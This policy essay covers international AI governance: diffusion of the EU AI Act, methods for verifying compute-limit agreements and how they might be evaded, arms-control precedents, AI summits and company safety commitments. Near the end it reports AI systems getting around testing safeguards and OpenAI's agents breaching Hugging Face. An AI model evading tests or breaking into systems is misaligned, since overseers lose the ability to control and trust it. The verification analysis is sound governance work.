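The details of California's Senate Bill 53 suggest mainly American origins. Its threshold of 10^26 operations had appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in an earlier Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, also drew on a report by experts whom Newsom had convened after the veto. The bill's main legal concepts, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct equivalent in the EU Act, according to research that Schwab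 and colleagues cite. Safety frameworks were already common among Californian companies, so both California and the EU may have copied them from industry.

European rules could still have helped indirectly, because a company already preparing safety reports for the AI Office had less to lose from a similar law at home. This is plausible, but showing it would take evidence from the negotiations, such as a company dropping its opposition because it already had to comply in Europe.

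EU rules on frontier models have therefore spread little. Schwab and colleagues found that no other jurisdiction in their sample had adopted the EU AI Act's category of "general-purpose AI model" by name. Outside South Korea, legislators who borrowed from the Act mostly borrowed its provisions on high-risk uses.

### Delays and American pressure

The EU has since postponed that part through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The duties on high-risk uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those on AI inside regulated products such as medical devices moved to August 2028. The delay weakens the Act as an example for others. *Risk without borders*, from Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, argues that a law has to be good before other countries will treat it as a model. A legislature may reasonably wait to see whether a law works before copying it.

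Takshashila Institution's *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025) goes further, arguing that geopolitics has reversed the effect and that the EU now follows the United States and China in promoting AI. But the delay mostly doesn't affect frontier developers. The duties on general-purpose models began on time in August 2025, and the date for enforcing them didn't change, though the Code was about two months late.

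For these models, the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to make a code binding on companies that hadn't signed, which helps a company like Meta. But it also made some providers report serious incidents directly to the AI Office instead of to national authorities, which should give the office a better view of what is going wrong.

In April 2025 the American government tried to weaken the rules when its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code. The Commission published the Code anyway, and most of the big American developers signed. This counts against the claim that Europe simply gives way to American pressure, although the drafters might have written a stricter code without it.

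American pressure is also hard to separate from European opposition. Takshashila blames the stalled rollout on lobbying by industry and by the EU's own member states. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. They mostly cited cost and competitiveness, and might have got a delay even without American pressure.

The EU has so far held firm on rules that developers could follow fairly cheaply and given way on rules that would have burdened many European companies, which is close to what sceptics predicted. The Commission has more leverage now that it can issue fines, but using it could provoke American tariffs. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules discriminate against American technology companies. If the Commission ordered an American developer to make a costly change to a frontier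 model, it would have to decide whether enforcing the order was worth a trade dispute.

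## Would expertise in verifying AI agreements bring influence?

The United States and China could not fine each other for breaking an AI agreement, as the EU can fine companies that break its rules, so each would want a way to check that the other was complying. Countries that learn to do this checking hope it will earn them a place in the negotiations. In arms control, smaller countries' expertise has mostly made agreements workable once the great powers wanted them, and has sometimes improved the details, but it has rarely made a great power want an agreement. A more basic problem for AI verification is that Washington and Beijing have not yet agreed on any limit to verify.

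### What does a verifier have to establish?

Suppose the two governments agreed that no company may release a frontier model until testers have measured how much it helps people make biological weapons. Running the test is evaluation. Verification means confirming that the company released the same model the testers examined, that nobody changed the result, and that no company is training another model in an undeclared data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the authenticity of evaluations as a separate verification problem, alongside where AI chips are and whether anyone is using them for a large training run.

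Britain's record in evaluation is a useful start, but it doesn't make Britain an expert in verification, which needs different people. UK AISI's testers usually work with a developer that has invited them, but a verifier has to assume that the other side may be cheating, and so needs specialists in chips, networks and espionage as well as in AI models.

Any scheme starts with a limit precise enough that a breach would be clear. "No training run above 10^26 operations without agreed safety tests" is much better than "Humans must stay in control of AI", because under the second rule two governments could argue for years about whether a particular system complied. But a precise rule can still be the wrong one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that even solid proof that a company stayed under a computing limit leaves open whether the limit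 dealt with the danger.

The limit then has to correspond to something inspectors can measure, such as the number of chips in a building, and each side has to trust the measurement. China might suspect an American monitoring device of spying, and the United States might suspect a Chinese one of giving false readings. A third country looks most useful here because it could help design or inspect equipment that neither side would accept from the other.

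Finally, somebody has to respond to a breach. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to check AI agreements, doesn't specify what should follow detection. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, which would make stalling less attractive. But the real penalty would probably be a sanction, an export ban or withdrawal from the agreement. A middle power would have little influence over any of these if the offender were the United States or China.

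### What could inspectors notice?

Computing power is a promising thing to measure because it requires chips, buildings and electricity. For example, a training run might use 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. That speed is about 40% of the peak for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
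- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 = about 69 million chip-hours
- 69 million chip-hours ÷ 100,000 chips = about 694 hours, or 29 days

The same run takes longer on fewer chips. The power figures below assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

| Chips | Length of the run | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |
| 25,000 | 116 days | 35 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 14 megawatts |
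| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 1.4 megawatts |

A site with 100,000 chips would use about as much electricity as 400,000 British homes. It would need a large building, a high-capacity grid connection and a lot of cooling equipment, so an intelligence agency with satellites would have a good chance of finding it. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, even a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s can be detected. At that size the run would take more than nine months, by which time other developers might have moved ahead. But the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis, and researchers have done little work on facilities whose owners are trying to hide them.

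Finding the building is also easier than working out what its chips are doing. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one, and both uses take a lot of electricity. An electricity bill could therefore show that 100,000 chips were busy, but not whether their owner was breaking the agreement.

A 29-day run could start and finish between two quarterly inspections, so inspectors would need either equipment that stays on site or records that the operator can't easily falsify.

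The threshold would also go out of date. If a better training method halved the computation needed, a developer could train an equally capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations and stay below the threshold. Somebody would have to keep revising it, and that work might be a better opportunity for a technically skilled middle power than the inspections, since revising the threshold means deciding which models the agreement covers.

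### Which methods are ready?

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared computing is what its owner claims, and checking that no large-scale computing goes undeclared. They propose six layers of checks, so that a failure in one wouldn't ruin the scheme. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data moving between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

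The table groups the main proposals by what an inspector would do.

| Method | How ready it is | Main open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting: tracking who owns chips and where they are | Could start soon with existing technology | Chips outside the register, including those China makes for itself |
| Data-centre inspection: visits, interviews and power meters | Interviews are ready; suitable sensors need more work | Staff may lie, and power use doesn't reveal the purpose |
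| Workload checks: repeating part of a computation to see if the results match | Works in research on finished models | Checking a whole training run |
| Hardware-based reporting: chips or attached devices record what the chips do | Some chip security features are common; monitoring devices are mostly designs | Trusting whoever made the hardware |
| Cryptographic proofs: mathematical evidence that a computation followed the rules | Small demonstrations | Far too expensive for frontier training |

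Chip accounting is closest to practical use because the United States already wants it for another purpose. In July 2025 the Trump administration recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips to keep them out of countries such as China, according to Reuters' *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025). Members of Congress from both parties had introduced bills requiring such checks, but neither they nor the administration had settled how the technology would work or what it would cost.

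*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one possible way to check a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further. The paper presents export controls as a chance to test tools that a broader AI agreement might need later.

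Researchers have made some progress on checking AI workloads by repeating the computation. This is difficult because AI chips do many approximate calculations at the same time, and small differences in how they do them can change the result. An inspector who gets a slightly different answer may not know whether the cause is ordinary noise or a false record. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting a language model's exact outputs on four kinds of Nvidia chip. The verifier has to know the hardware, the software, the model's weights, how the operator split the work between chips, and how many requests the system was processing together, which changes from moment to moment. The method was used to check the running of a finished model, so it doesn't solve the problem of verifying how a developer trained one.

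The hardest question in hardware-based reporting is whose hardware to trust. A chip with the right security features could keep a detailed record of its own work, but China would have to believe that an American company had not built in a back door. Many existing chips might also need replacing. A separate device attached to the chips' network would avoid some of these problems, because both sides could inspect it before installation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a schematic design for one such device, which would record traffic for both sides to check later.

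Cryptography could in theory remove much of the need for trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could prove that it had run a particular safety test correctly without revealing the model. Producing such a proof takes far more computing power than the original calculation, which rules it out for a frontier training run. A simpler method, which already takes little computing power, is for a developer to publish a digital fingerprint of a model before testing. Inspectors can later check whether the model in use has the same fingerprint.

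Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, which is encouraging, but those answers still have to be turned into working equipment. They expect that it will be possible to get around the technical layers until much more research is done, and they published their report as a working paper before formal peer review. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, also concludes that most promising verification technologies have no working prototype.

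The tools could also do harm. A device that inspects a rival's data centre might leak the rival's models, and a chip that can report a violation might also let somebody switch it off remotely. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that publishing research on verification could help people who want to avoid detection, which is one reason a government might do some of this work in secret. But secret work would do less to persuade a rival to trust the result.

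### What did smaller countries contribute to arms control?

The nuclear test ban is the best precedent for a middle power that wants to specialise in verification. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they couldn't agree on how many inspections each would allow. So a lack of trusted checks affected what the great powers agreed to.

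In 1976 Sweden proposed that the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts on detecting underground explosions. Over the next two decades the group worked out how countries should record seismic signals, exchange the data and analyse them together. It ran large international trials in 1984 and 1991, and began a third in 1995. Swedish scientists chaired the group, and a scientist from NORSAR, Norway's seismic array, served as its scientific secretary.

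The American money for NORSAR came through Project Vela, a Pentagon research programme on detecting nuclear explosions. IFP now cites Vela as a model for American spending on AI verification.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, twenty years after Sweden's proposal. Its monitoring system drew heavily on the experts' work, and NORSAR became part of it. Countries that couldn't have forced a superpower to stop testing therefore designed much of the system for checking compliance.

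It is much harder to argue that they caused the superpowers to stop testing. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before negotiations on the treaty began. The end of the Cold War and political pressure at home are better explanations. In 1999 the US Senate refused to approve the treaty, and opponents still complained that it was impossible to verify properly. The treaty opened for signature thirty years ago and has not come into force. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests but could not prevent them.

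The seismologists arguably made a test ban workable and removed one of the arguments against it. This matters much more if a government sincerely wants an agreement and fears that the other side will cheat than if it is using verification as an excuse not to sign.

British work on chemical weapons may be a better example of influence. Between 1988 and 1990 Britain held mock inspections at its own sensitive sites to find out whether inspectors could confirm compliance without learning unrelated secrets. These trials helped to show that "managed access" could work. The Chemical Weapons Convention later included this approach, which lets a country cover equipment or restrict where inspectors go as long as it finds other ways to answer their concerns. Britain had helped to solve a problem that made the United States and the Soviet Union reluctant to accept inspections, though it hadn't persuaded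 either country to give up chemical weapons.

The UK–Norway project on dismantling nuclear warheads, which began in 2007, dealt with a similar problem and has had less effect. An inspector needs to know that an object is a real warhead, but its owner can't reveal the design, and international law forbids giving such information to a country without nuclear weapons. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear-armed state, and British participants played inspectors from a state without them. The two countries also developed an "information barrier", a device that measures an object's radiation and shows only whether it meets an agreed standard.

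The United States and Sweden later joined Britain and Norway for a larger exercise. The work gave non-nuclear states a way to take part in inspections, and it is probably the closest precedent for checking an AI model without seeing its weights. But nearly two decades after the project started, no treaty has required a nuclear power to dismantle warheads under this kind of inspection.

Great powers can also work out verification without a third country. In 1988 the Americans and Soviets each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, in the Joint Verification Experiment. Two years later they ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. Third countries had improved seismology, but they didn't run this experiment or broker the deal.

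### Why is AI harder to check than a nuclear test?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards. A seismometer, for example, can record an underground explosion in another country without that country's permission. By contrast, methods for interpreting the inside of an AI model are not mature enough to give conclusive evidence that all experts would accept.

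This contrast is overstated for agreements about computing power, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use. It holds for agreements about what a model can do or how it behaves, because even tests that find no problems are weak evidence of safety.

A test ban also prohibits an event that countries can do without. An AI agreement would have to allow almost everything data centres do and forbid only a small part, and the permitted work would be extremely valuable to private companies. Norway could share earthquake recordings without revealing commercial secrets, but a verifier inside an OpenAI or DeepSeek data centre would be close to secrets worth billions. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may get in the way before technical limits do.

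Unlike warheads, AI models can also be copied, so a developer that deletes a model could still have a copy on a few storage drives. Verification can therefore do more to prevent a large training run, or to monitor large-scale use, than to undo a run that has already happened.

There may also be too little time to develop verification methods. The seismic experts had twenty years to work on a problem whose physics stayed the same. AI chips change every year or two, and several developers expect AI systems to take over much of their research before long. A verification method that matured in the 2040s would probably be too late to help with the decisions people are worried about now.

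### Who pays for verification research?

Private donors have paid for much of the visible work on AI verification. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants for hardware that could prove compliance while protecting secrets. About two-thirds came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund made its recommendations in the second half of 2024, so researchers presumably spent much of the money in 2025. The largest grant to a single organisation, $1.2 million, went to Amodo Design, an engineering company in Sheffield.

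Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, said in *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* that it planned to give out between $2 million and $10 million for prototypes, secure enclosures and attempts to break them. Longview intended the work to support export controls and the protection of models as well as international agreements. It directed more than $50 million in 2025, but that total covers all its causes, including nuclear weapons, so it doesn't show how much went to verification.

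Britain has also provided some public money through ARIA, which funded a project on checking AI safety while protecting privacy. The University of Birmingham's *Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification* lists the project as running from April 2025 to September 2026. Ammann and Dalrymple, two of the people behind ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, make the case for more of this work in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*. They argue that governments currently have to choose between too little oversight and intrusive oversight, because today's AI hardware and software don't provide trustworthy checks that protect privacy.

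*The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026), by Amodo's head, Tom Milton, gives the best estimate of the field's size. It puts total spending on technical verification for international coordination at less than £15 million, and possibly as little as £5–10 million. Milton thought only about 15 engineers in the world were working on it full-time. He admits he has a commercial interest in making the field look neglected, but his numbers are believable. If Longview gave out what it planned, its round and the 2024 grants together came to between £4.6 million and £10.5 million.

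Even the top of Milton's range, £15 million for all the years so far, is a quarter of UK AISI's regular annual budget, so a government could become one of the largest funders almost immediately.

### Should Britain or another middle power lead?

Milton wants UK AISI to create a verification team, which would first review existing projects such as a pilot that Amodo is building. The institute would then award grants and organise joint experiments with developers and other governments. He suggests using Britain's public supercomputers and new data-centre zones as test sites, much as Britain once used its sensitive sites for mock weapons inspections. He believes a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead.

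Cavanaugh and Camilleri also suggest that UK AISI could specialise in verification, in partnership with ARIA. They think the institute could act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower controls it. But they advise it not to become a research funder, as that could overstretch its technical staff. Milton's plan could avoid this problem if ARIA ran the grants, although ARIA has become less hopeful about international agreement on its own safety scheme.

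Because the price is low, an early lead is as easy to lose as it is to gain. IFP wants DARPA to build complete prototypes, the National Science Foundation to fund the underlying science, and an industry body to build a pilot data centre where outsiders could verify the work. It also wants American intelligence agencies to get better at finding foreign computing centres without anyone's cooperation. If the US government accepted even part of this, a British programme of £10 million might soon look small in comparison.

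American dominance might not be enough, because China would have to trust the equipment. But the most likely third countries are not clearly neutral either. In November 2026, Britain and Singapore joined the United States and seven other countries in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains that includes cooperation against the smuggling and theft of AI technology. A Chinese spokeswoman, asked about the agreement, said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

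Enforcing export controls is the most likely early market for verification technology, but the controls are meant to stop China from getting chips. A middle power that developed the technology for this market might therefore find it harder to offer it to Beijing as an impartial way to verify an agreement.

However, neutrality may matter less than it seems. Norway was a member of NATO throughout the Cold War, and its scientists still played a central part in designing the test-ban network. The treaty gives member states access to the raw data, so they can do their own analysis instead of trusting Norway's. An AI equivalent would use open designs that American and Chinese engineers could both take apart. A middle power could contribute a good deal to those designs, but it would then have no secret know-how to withhold in negotiations.

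### Is anyone asking for verification?

In the clearest request so far, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter on 28 July 2026 asking for technical and governance tools to slow the automation of AI development if necessary. Milton later put the number at over 1,300. The signatories addressed the request to the American government, so it is evidence of demand for the tools but not for British leadership.

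Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a related reason for not slowing down, which is that enforceable agreements with geopolitical adversaries are hard to make. If he means it, better verification would remove an obstacle to slowing down. It would also test whether he means it, since a company can comfortably support a slowdown it believes is impossible.

Several governments also want some form of verification. In September 2026 Finland and Norway launched a statement asking UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and "enable verification" (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. In November Andy Burnham called for independent experts to check that developers are managing serious risks, as part of a compact he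 hopes the G20 will agree (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Independent checks on companies are closer to what UK AISI already does than to checking whether China is keeping a promise to the United States.

The US and China, the two governments that matter most, have asked for much less. Their planned channel for warning each other about AI incidents was not yet working in mid-November. They have discussed sharing ways to test models, which wouldn't require either to accept limits or inspections. Kyle Chan of Brookings called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. For now, demand for verification expertise comes mainly from people who would like an agreement rather than from the governments that would have to sign it.

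That isn't a decisive reason to wait, because the seismic experts had worked for more than seventeen years before formal negotiations on the test ban began, and the treaty might have taken much longer without them. But their instruments also recorded earthquakes, which gave governments a reason to keep paying. AI verification needs a similar everyday use to stay funded through a long wait. Milton suggests using it to let customers check that a company is running the model they are paying for.

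## Do summits, networks and joint reports shape international agreements?

Countries that want an AI agreement can try to persuade the great powers to want one too. Since 2023 they have mostly tried through summits, joint scientific reports and a network of safety institutes. These efforts gave several companies a deadline for publishing safety policies and encouraged governments to set up testing institutes. But no summit has limited what American or Chinese developers may build, and no other country took part when the United States and China began their own AI talks in 2026.

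### What did the four summits produce?

| Summit | Host's aim | Main documents | Who stayed out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Get governments to take extreme risks seriously | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No major AI power, though China wasn't part of the testing agreement | British and American institutes, and a joint scientific report |
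| Seoul, May 2024 | Turn concern into specific promises | Safety commitments by 16 companies, and a plan for a network of institutes | China did not sign the ministers' statement | Most of the large developers published safety policies |
| Paris, February 2025 | Attract investment and widen access to AI | Declaration by 61 countries, including China and India | The US and Britain | Few promises were specific enough to check |
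| New Delhi, February 2026 | Bring the benefits of AI to developing countries | Voluntary declaration by nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | No major AI power | Companies had promised to share data on AI use and test models in more languages |

More governments signed the summit declarations as the texts became less demanding. At Bletchley, governments acknowledged that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. In New Delhi, they mostly endorsed voluntary cooperation on access and skills. The United States signed in New Delhi even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI in his speech there. A signature is therefore weak evidence of what a government will accept.

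The American and British refusals to sign the Paris declaration were more informative. *4 Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Vice-President J. D. Vance complained of "excessive regulation" in Europe. Britain, which had hosted the first summit only fifteen months earlier, cited concerns about national security and global governance, and denied that it was siding with Washington. The investment sums also suggest how far the agenda had moved from safety. *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* (Aktuálně.cz) reports that President Macron expected €109 billion of AI investment in France, and that the European Commission hoped to raise €200 billion across the EU.

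Summits seem to have had their clearest effect on the host governments. Britain announced its institute a week before the Bletchley summit, and South Korea announced plans for one at the Seoul summit. In October 2024, the think tank CSIS predicted in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* that France might use its own summit to name an official institute, and France did so less than two weeks before the summit began. India also announced an institute about a year before the New Delhi summit. Some of these governments would probably have acted eventually, but hosting a summit gives a leader a good reason to have something ready to announce.

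### Did the Seoul commitments change what companies did?

The company promises in Seoul are the best test of the summits, because they were specific and had a deadline. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, saying what level of risk from its models would be intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't do so. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later.

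METR counted twelve companies with published policies by March 2025, all of them signatories.

| Group | Companies | Would they have published anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Published before the summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Yes for Anthropic and OpenAI; less clear for Google, which published four days before the summit |
| Published between the summit and March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | Some perhaps, but probably later |
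| Not on METR's list by March 2025 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | – |

At most, then, the commitments led nine of the twenty signatories to publish, or ten with Google. Six of the nine published in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, which is good evidence that the deadline mattered. The EU was also drafting its code for frontier developers, which gave the companies another reason to write a framework, but the code had no deadline that February.

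A published framework can still be weak. xAI met the deadline with a draft that covered only future models, and it didn't release a final version until August. Eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones, weren't on METR's list a month after the deadline, and they seem to have faced no consequences.

Companies that had met the deadline then loosened their policies. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Anthropic went further in February 2026, dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Transformer reported. The most demanding part of the Seoul commitments was the promise not to build a model whose risks the company couldn't control. Anthropic had been the first company to adopt such a policy, but it dropped its pledge because of competition, which the commitments were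 supposed to protect against.

Nobody was responsible for enforcing the promises. In August 2025 sixty British members of Parliament accused Google of breaking them by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, weeks before publishing the model's safety information. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The accusation brought some bad publicity, but no government acted on it.

The promise to publish has lasted better because California, the developers' home state, made it law. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. According to the law's findings, publishing such frameworks was already an industry practice among major developers, but their reporting was inconsistent. Seoul had helped spread the practice from three companies to twelve, which probably made it easier for California to present the duty as something the industry already accepted. The law does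 not include the more demanding promise to stop, which remained voluntary and started to weaken.

### The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus

At Bletchley, governments also commissioned a joint report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, on what scientists know about the risks of general-purpose AI. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts wrote the second edition, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

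The International AI Safety Report sets out evidence and disagreements but makes no policy recommendations. That makes it easier for experts from rival countries to work on it together, but it also lets governments praise the report without acting. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

The best-documented link between the report and a law is again in California, where the experts whose work informed Senate Bill 53 had cited it. This connects a British summit to an American law. It is less clear whether the law would have been different without the report, because the experts knew the underlying research and could have cited that instead.

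The report's influence is difficult to isolate because Bengio also helped to lead the drafting of the EU's code and organise the Singapore Consensus, and his non-profit LawZero endorsed a declaration in Paris in November 2026. An idea that appears in all of these documents may have spread because governments read the report, or because the same small group of people is repeatedly invited to take part.

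The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities. More than 100 people from eleven countries, including American and Chinese researchers and staff of the leading developers, met in Singapore in April 2025 and grouped the priorities into three areas: assessing risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and controlling them once they are in use. The organisers argued that rivals can share some of this research without losing a competitive advantage, because everyone suffers if a system goes badly wrong.

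Getting American and Chinese experts to agree on anything about AI was an achievement for a country of six million people. But the experts agreed only on what to study, and their agreement didn't oblige any government to pay for the work. No law or standard is known to be based on it. It is more likely to have influenced research funders. UK AISI's Alignment Project, for instance, opened for applications less than three months later and covers some of the same topics. That overlap is weak evidence of influence, though, because UK AISI had its own researchers and its own list of problems.

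### What has the network of institutes done?

The United States initiated the international network of safety institutes, which Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched in Seoul. Its first ten members were the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. CSIS argued in 2024 that the United States should keep leading the network because the resulting practices would mostly affect American companies. The founding statement set no specific goals, but said that members "may" coordinate research, share information and develop tests together.

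They have run at least three joint tests:

1. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1. They wanted to learn why different teams get different results from the same model.
2. In early 2025 institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. Safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and the testers found that people still had to check the marks that an AI model gave.
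3. In mid-2025 they tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber risks.

This is useful scientific work. A small institute can learn a lot by running the same test as UK AISI and comparing results, and a company would find it hard to dismiss weak safeguards in Japanese if several governments had measured them. But Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma were already public, so the first two exercises couldn't have changed whether or when their developers released them. The exercises could have led to better safeguards in later versions, but there is no public record of a developer crediting the network with any.

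The timing was also unhelpful. CSIS thought the EU AI Office might draw on the network's work when preparing its code if that work was mature enough by the May 2025 deadline, but by then the members had done only two small exercises.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name drops "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done with theirs. Dropping the word may have helped keep the United States involved. The new name also describes the network's work fairly accurately, since the members compare measurements and have no common position on what a developer should do about them.

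### The Norwegian and Finnish call

On 21 September 2026 Norway and Finland launched a joint statement calling for stronger control of frontier AI. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries behind it at 21, while other press reports put it at 20. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

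Besides proposing an international institution, the signatories asked governments to share reports of serious incidents and to make sure that every region has access to trusted testing. They also called on companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing", with enough access for independent evaluators, which is an odd request because only a government can make testing mandatory. The EU countries on the list already have a law that requires some testing. If Canada, Australia or Singapore passed one and cited the call, that would be evidence of influence. Hindustan Times noted that the call is not binding and doesn't specify which capabilities should trigger action.

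Recent events seem to have persuaded some leaders to sign. The text they signed mentions AI systems getting around testing safeguards and breaking into real systems, which The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) linked to the July breach of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave the more general reason that the risks cross borders, so safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

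Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) described Britain as "noticeably absent". The government may have wanted to avoid annoying the White House while trying to protect UK AISI's access to new models. This is a guess, but it fits the foreign secretary's speech to the UN Security Council two days later, which described UK AISI as working "hand in glove with the United States" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

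### Can Canada build a coalition?

Canada has been more willing to organise other middle powers. In January 2026 its prime minister, Mark Carney, called on them to form an alliance. In September, The National's *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI* (2026) argued that American policy was creating an opportunity for one. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, brought together ministers from like-minded countries on 18 September. In October he said at Chatham House that democracies should form coalitions to build AI as well as govern it.

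The most concrete result so far came in October, when Canada and Britain, which already worked closely together, renewed a 2024 agreement on AI safety. They plan to develop compatible security standards, exchange staff and coordinate some evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). They will share some sensitive information through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States, so even this partnership isn't fully separate from Washington.

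Some Canadians doubt that their country has much bargaining power. At a meeting in Ottawa in June, a policy adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". BetaKit, which could not name speakers under the event's rules, reported that the adviser saw this lack of leverage as a reason to build a coalition. Another speaker said that employees of American developers wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate" because they didn't trust their own government. This account is second-hand and anonymous, and it is unclear what those employees could do to help. The same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked for a US-led coalition, and Carney reportedly agreed that the US could lead one.

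### What did governments promise in Paris in November?

President Macron held another meeting on 9 November 2026, partly by video. About fifty people took part, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the US treasury secretary, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The meeting ended with a declaration that both governments and companies signed.

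The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a day later, added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but the United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not. The later version also added "verification" to the agreed list of urgent priorities, without specifying who would verify what.

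The declaration cites the Seoul commitments and the September call, and gives the network of institutes a role in making test results comparable. This shows that officials use earlier work when they write new statements. That influence is real but modest, because citing an earlier declaration doesn't in itself change anyone's conduct.

Some of the promises would be easy to check. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and put them in a public repository. Developers also agreed to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training. The commitment on independent evaluation is much weaker, since developers need only support it "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could read as permission to carry on as before.

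The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. The declaration will have achieved more than most such declarations if the repository exists by the end of 2027 and contains results that developers would have preferred to keep private.

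### Did UK AISI's letter change British policy?

The strongest evidence that expert work affects governments comes from Britain. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter. It warned that "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, was much closer because developers were increasingly using AI to build their next models. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities might outpace people's ability to control them. It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

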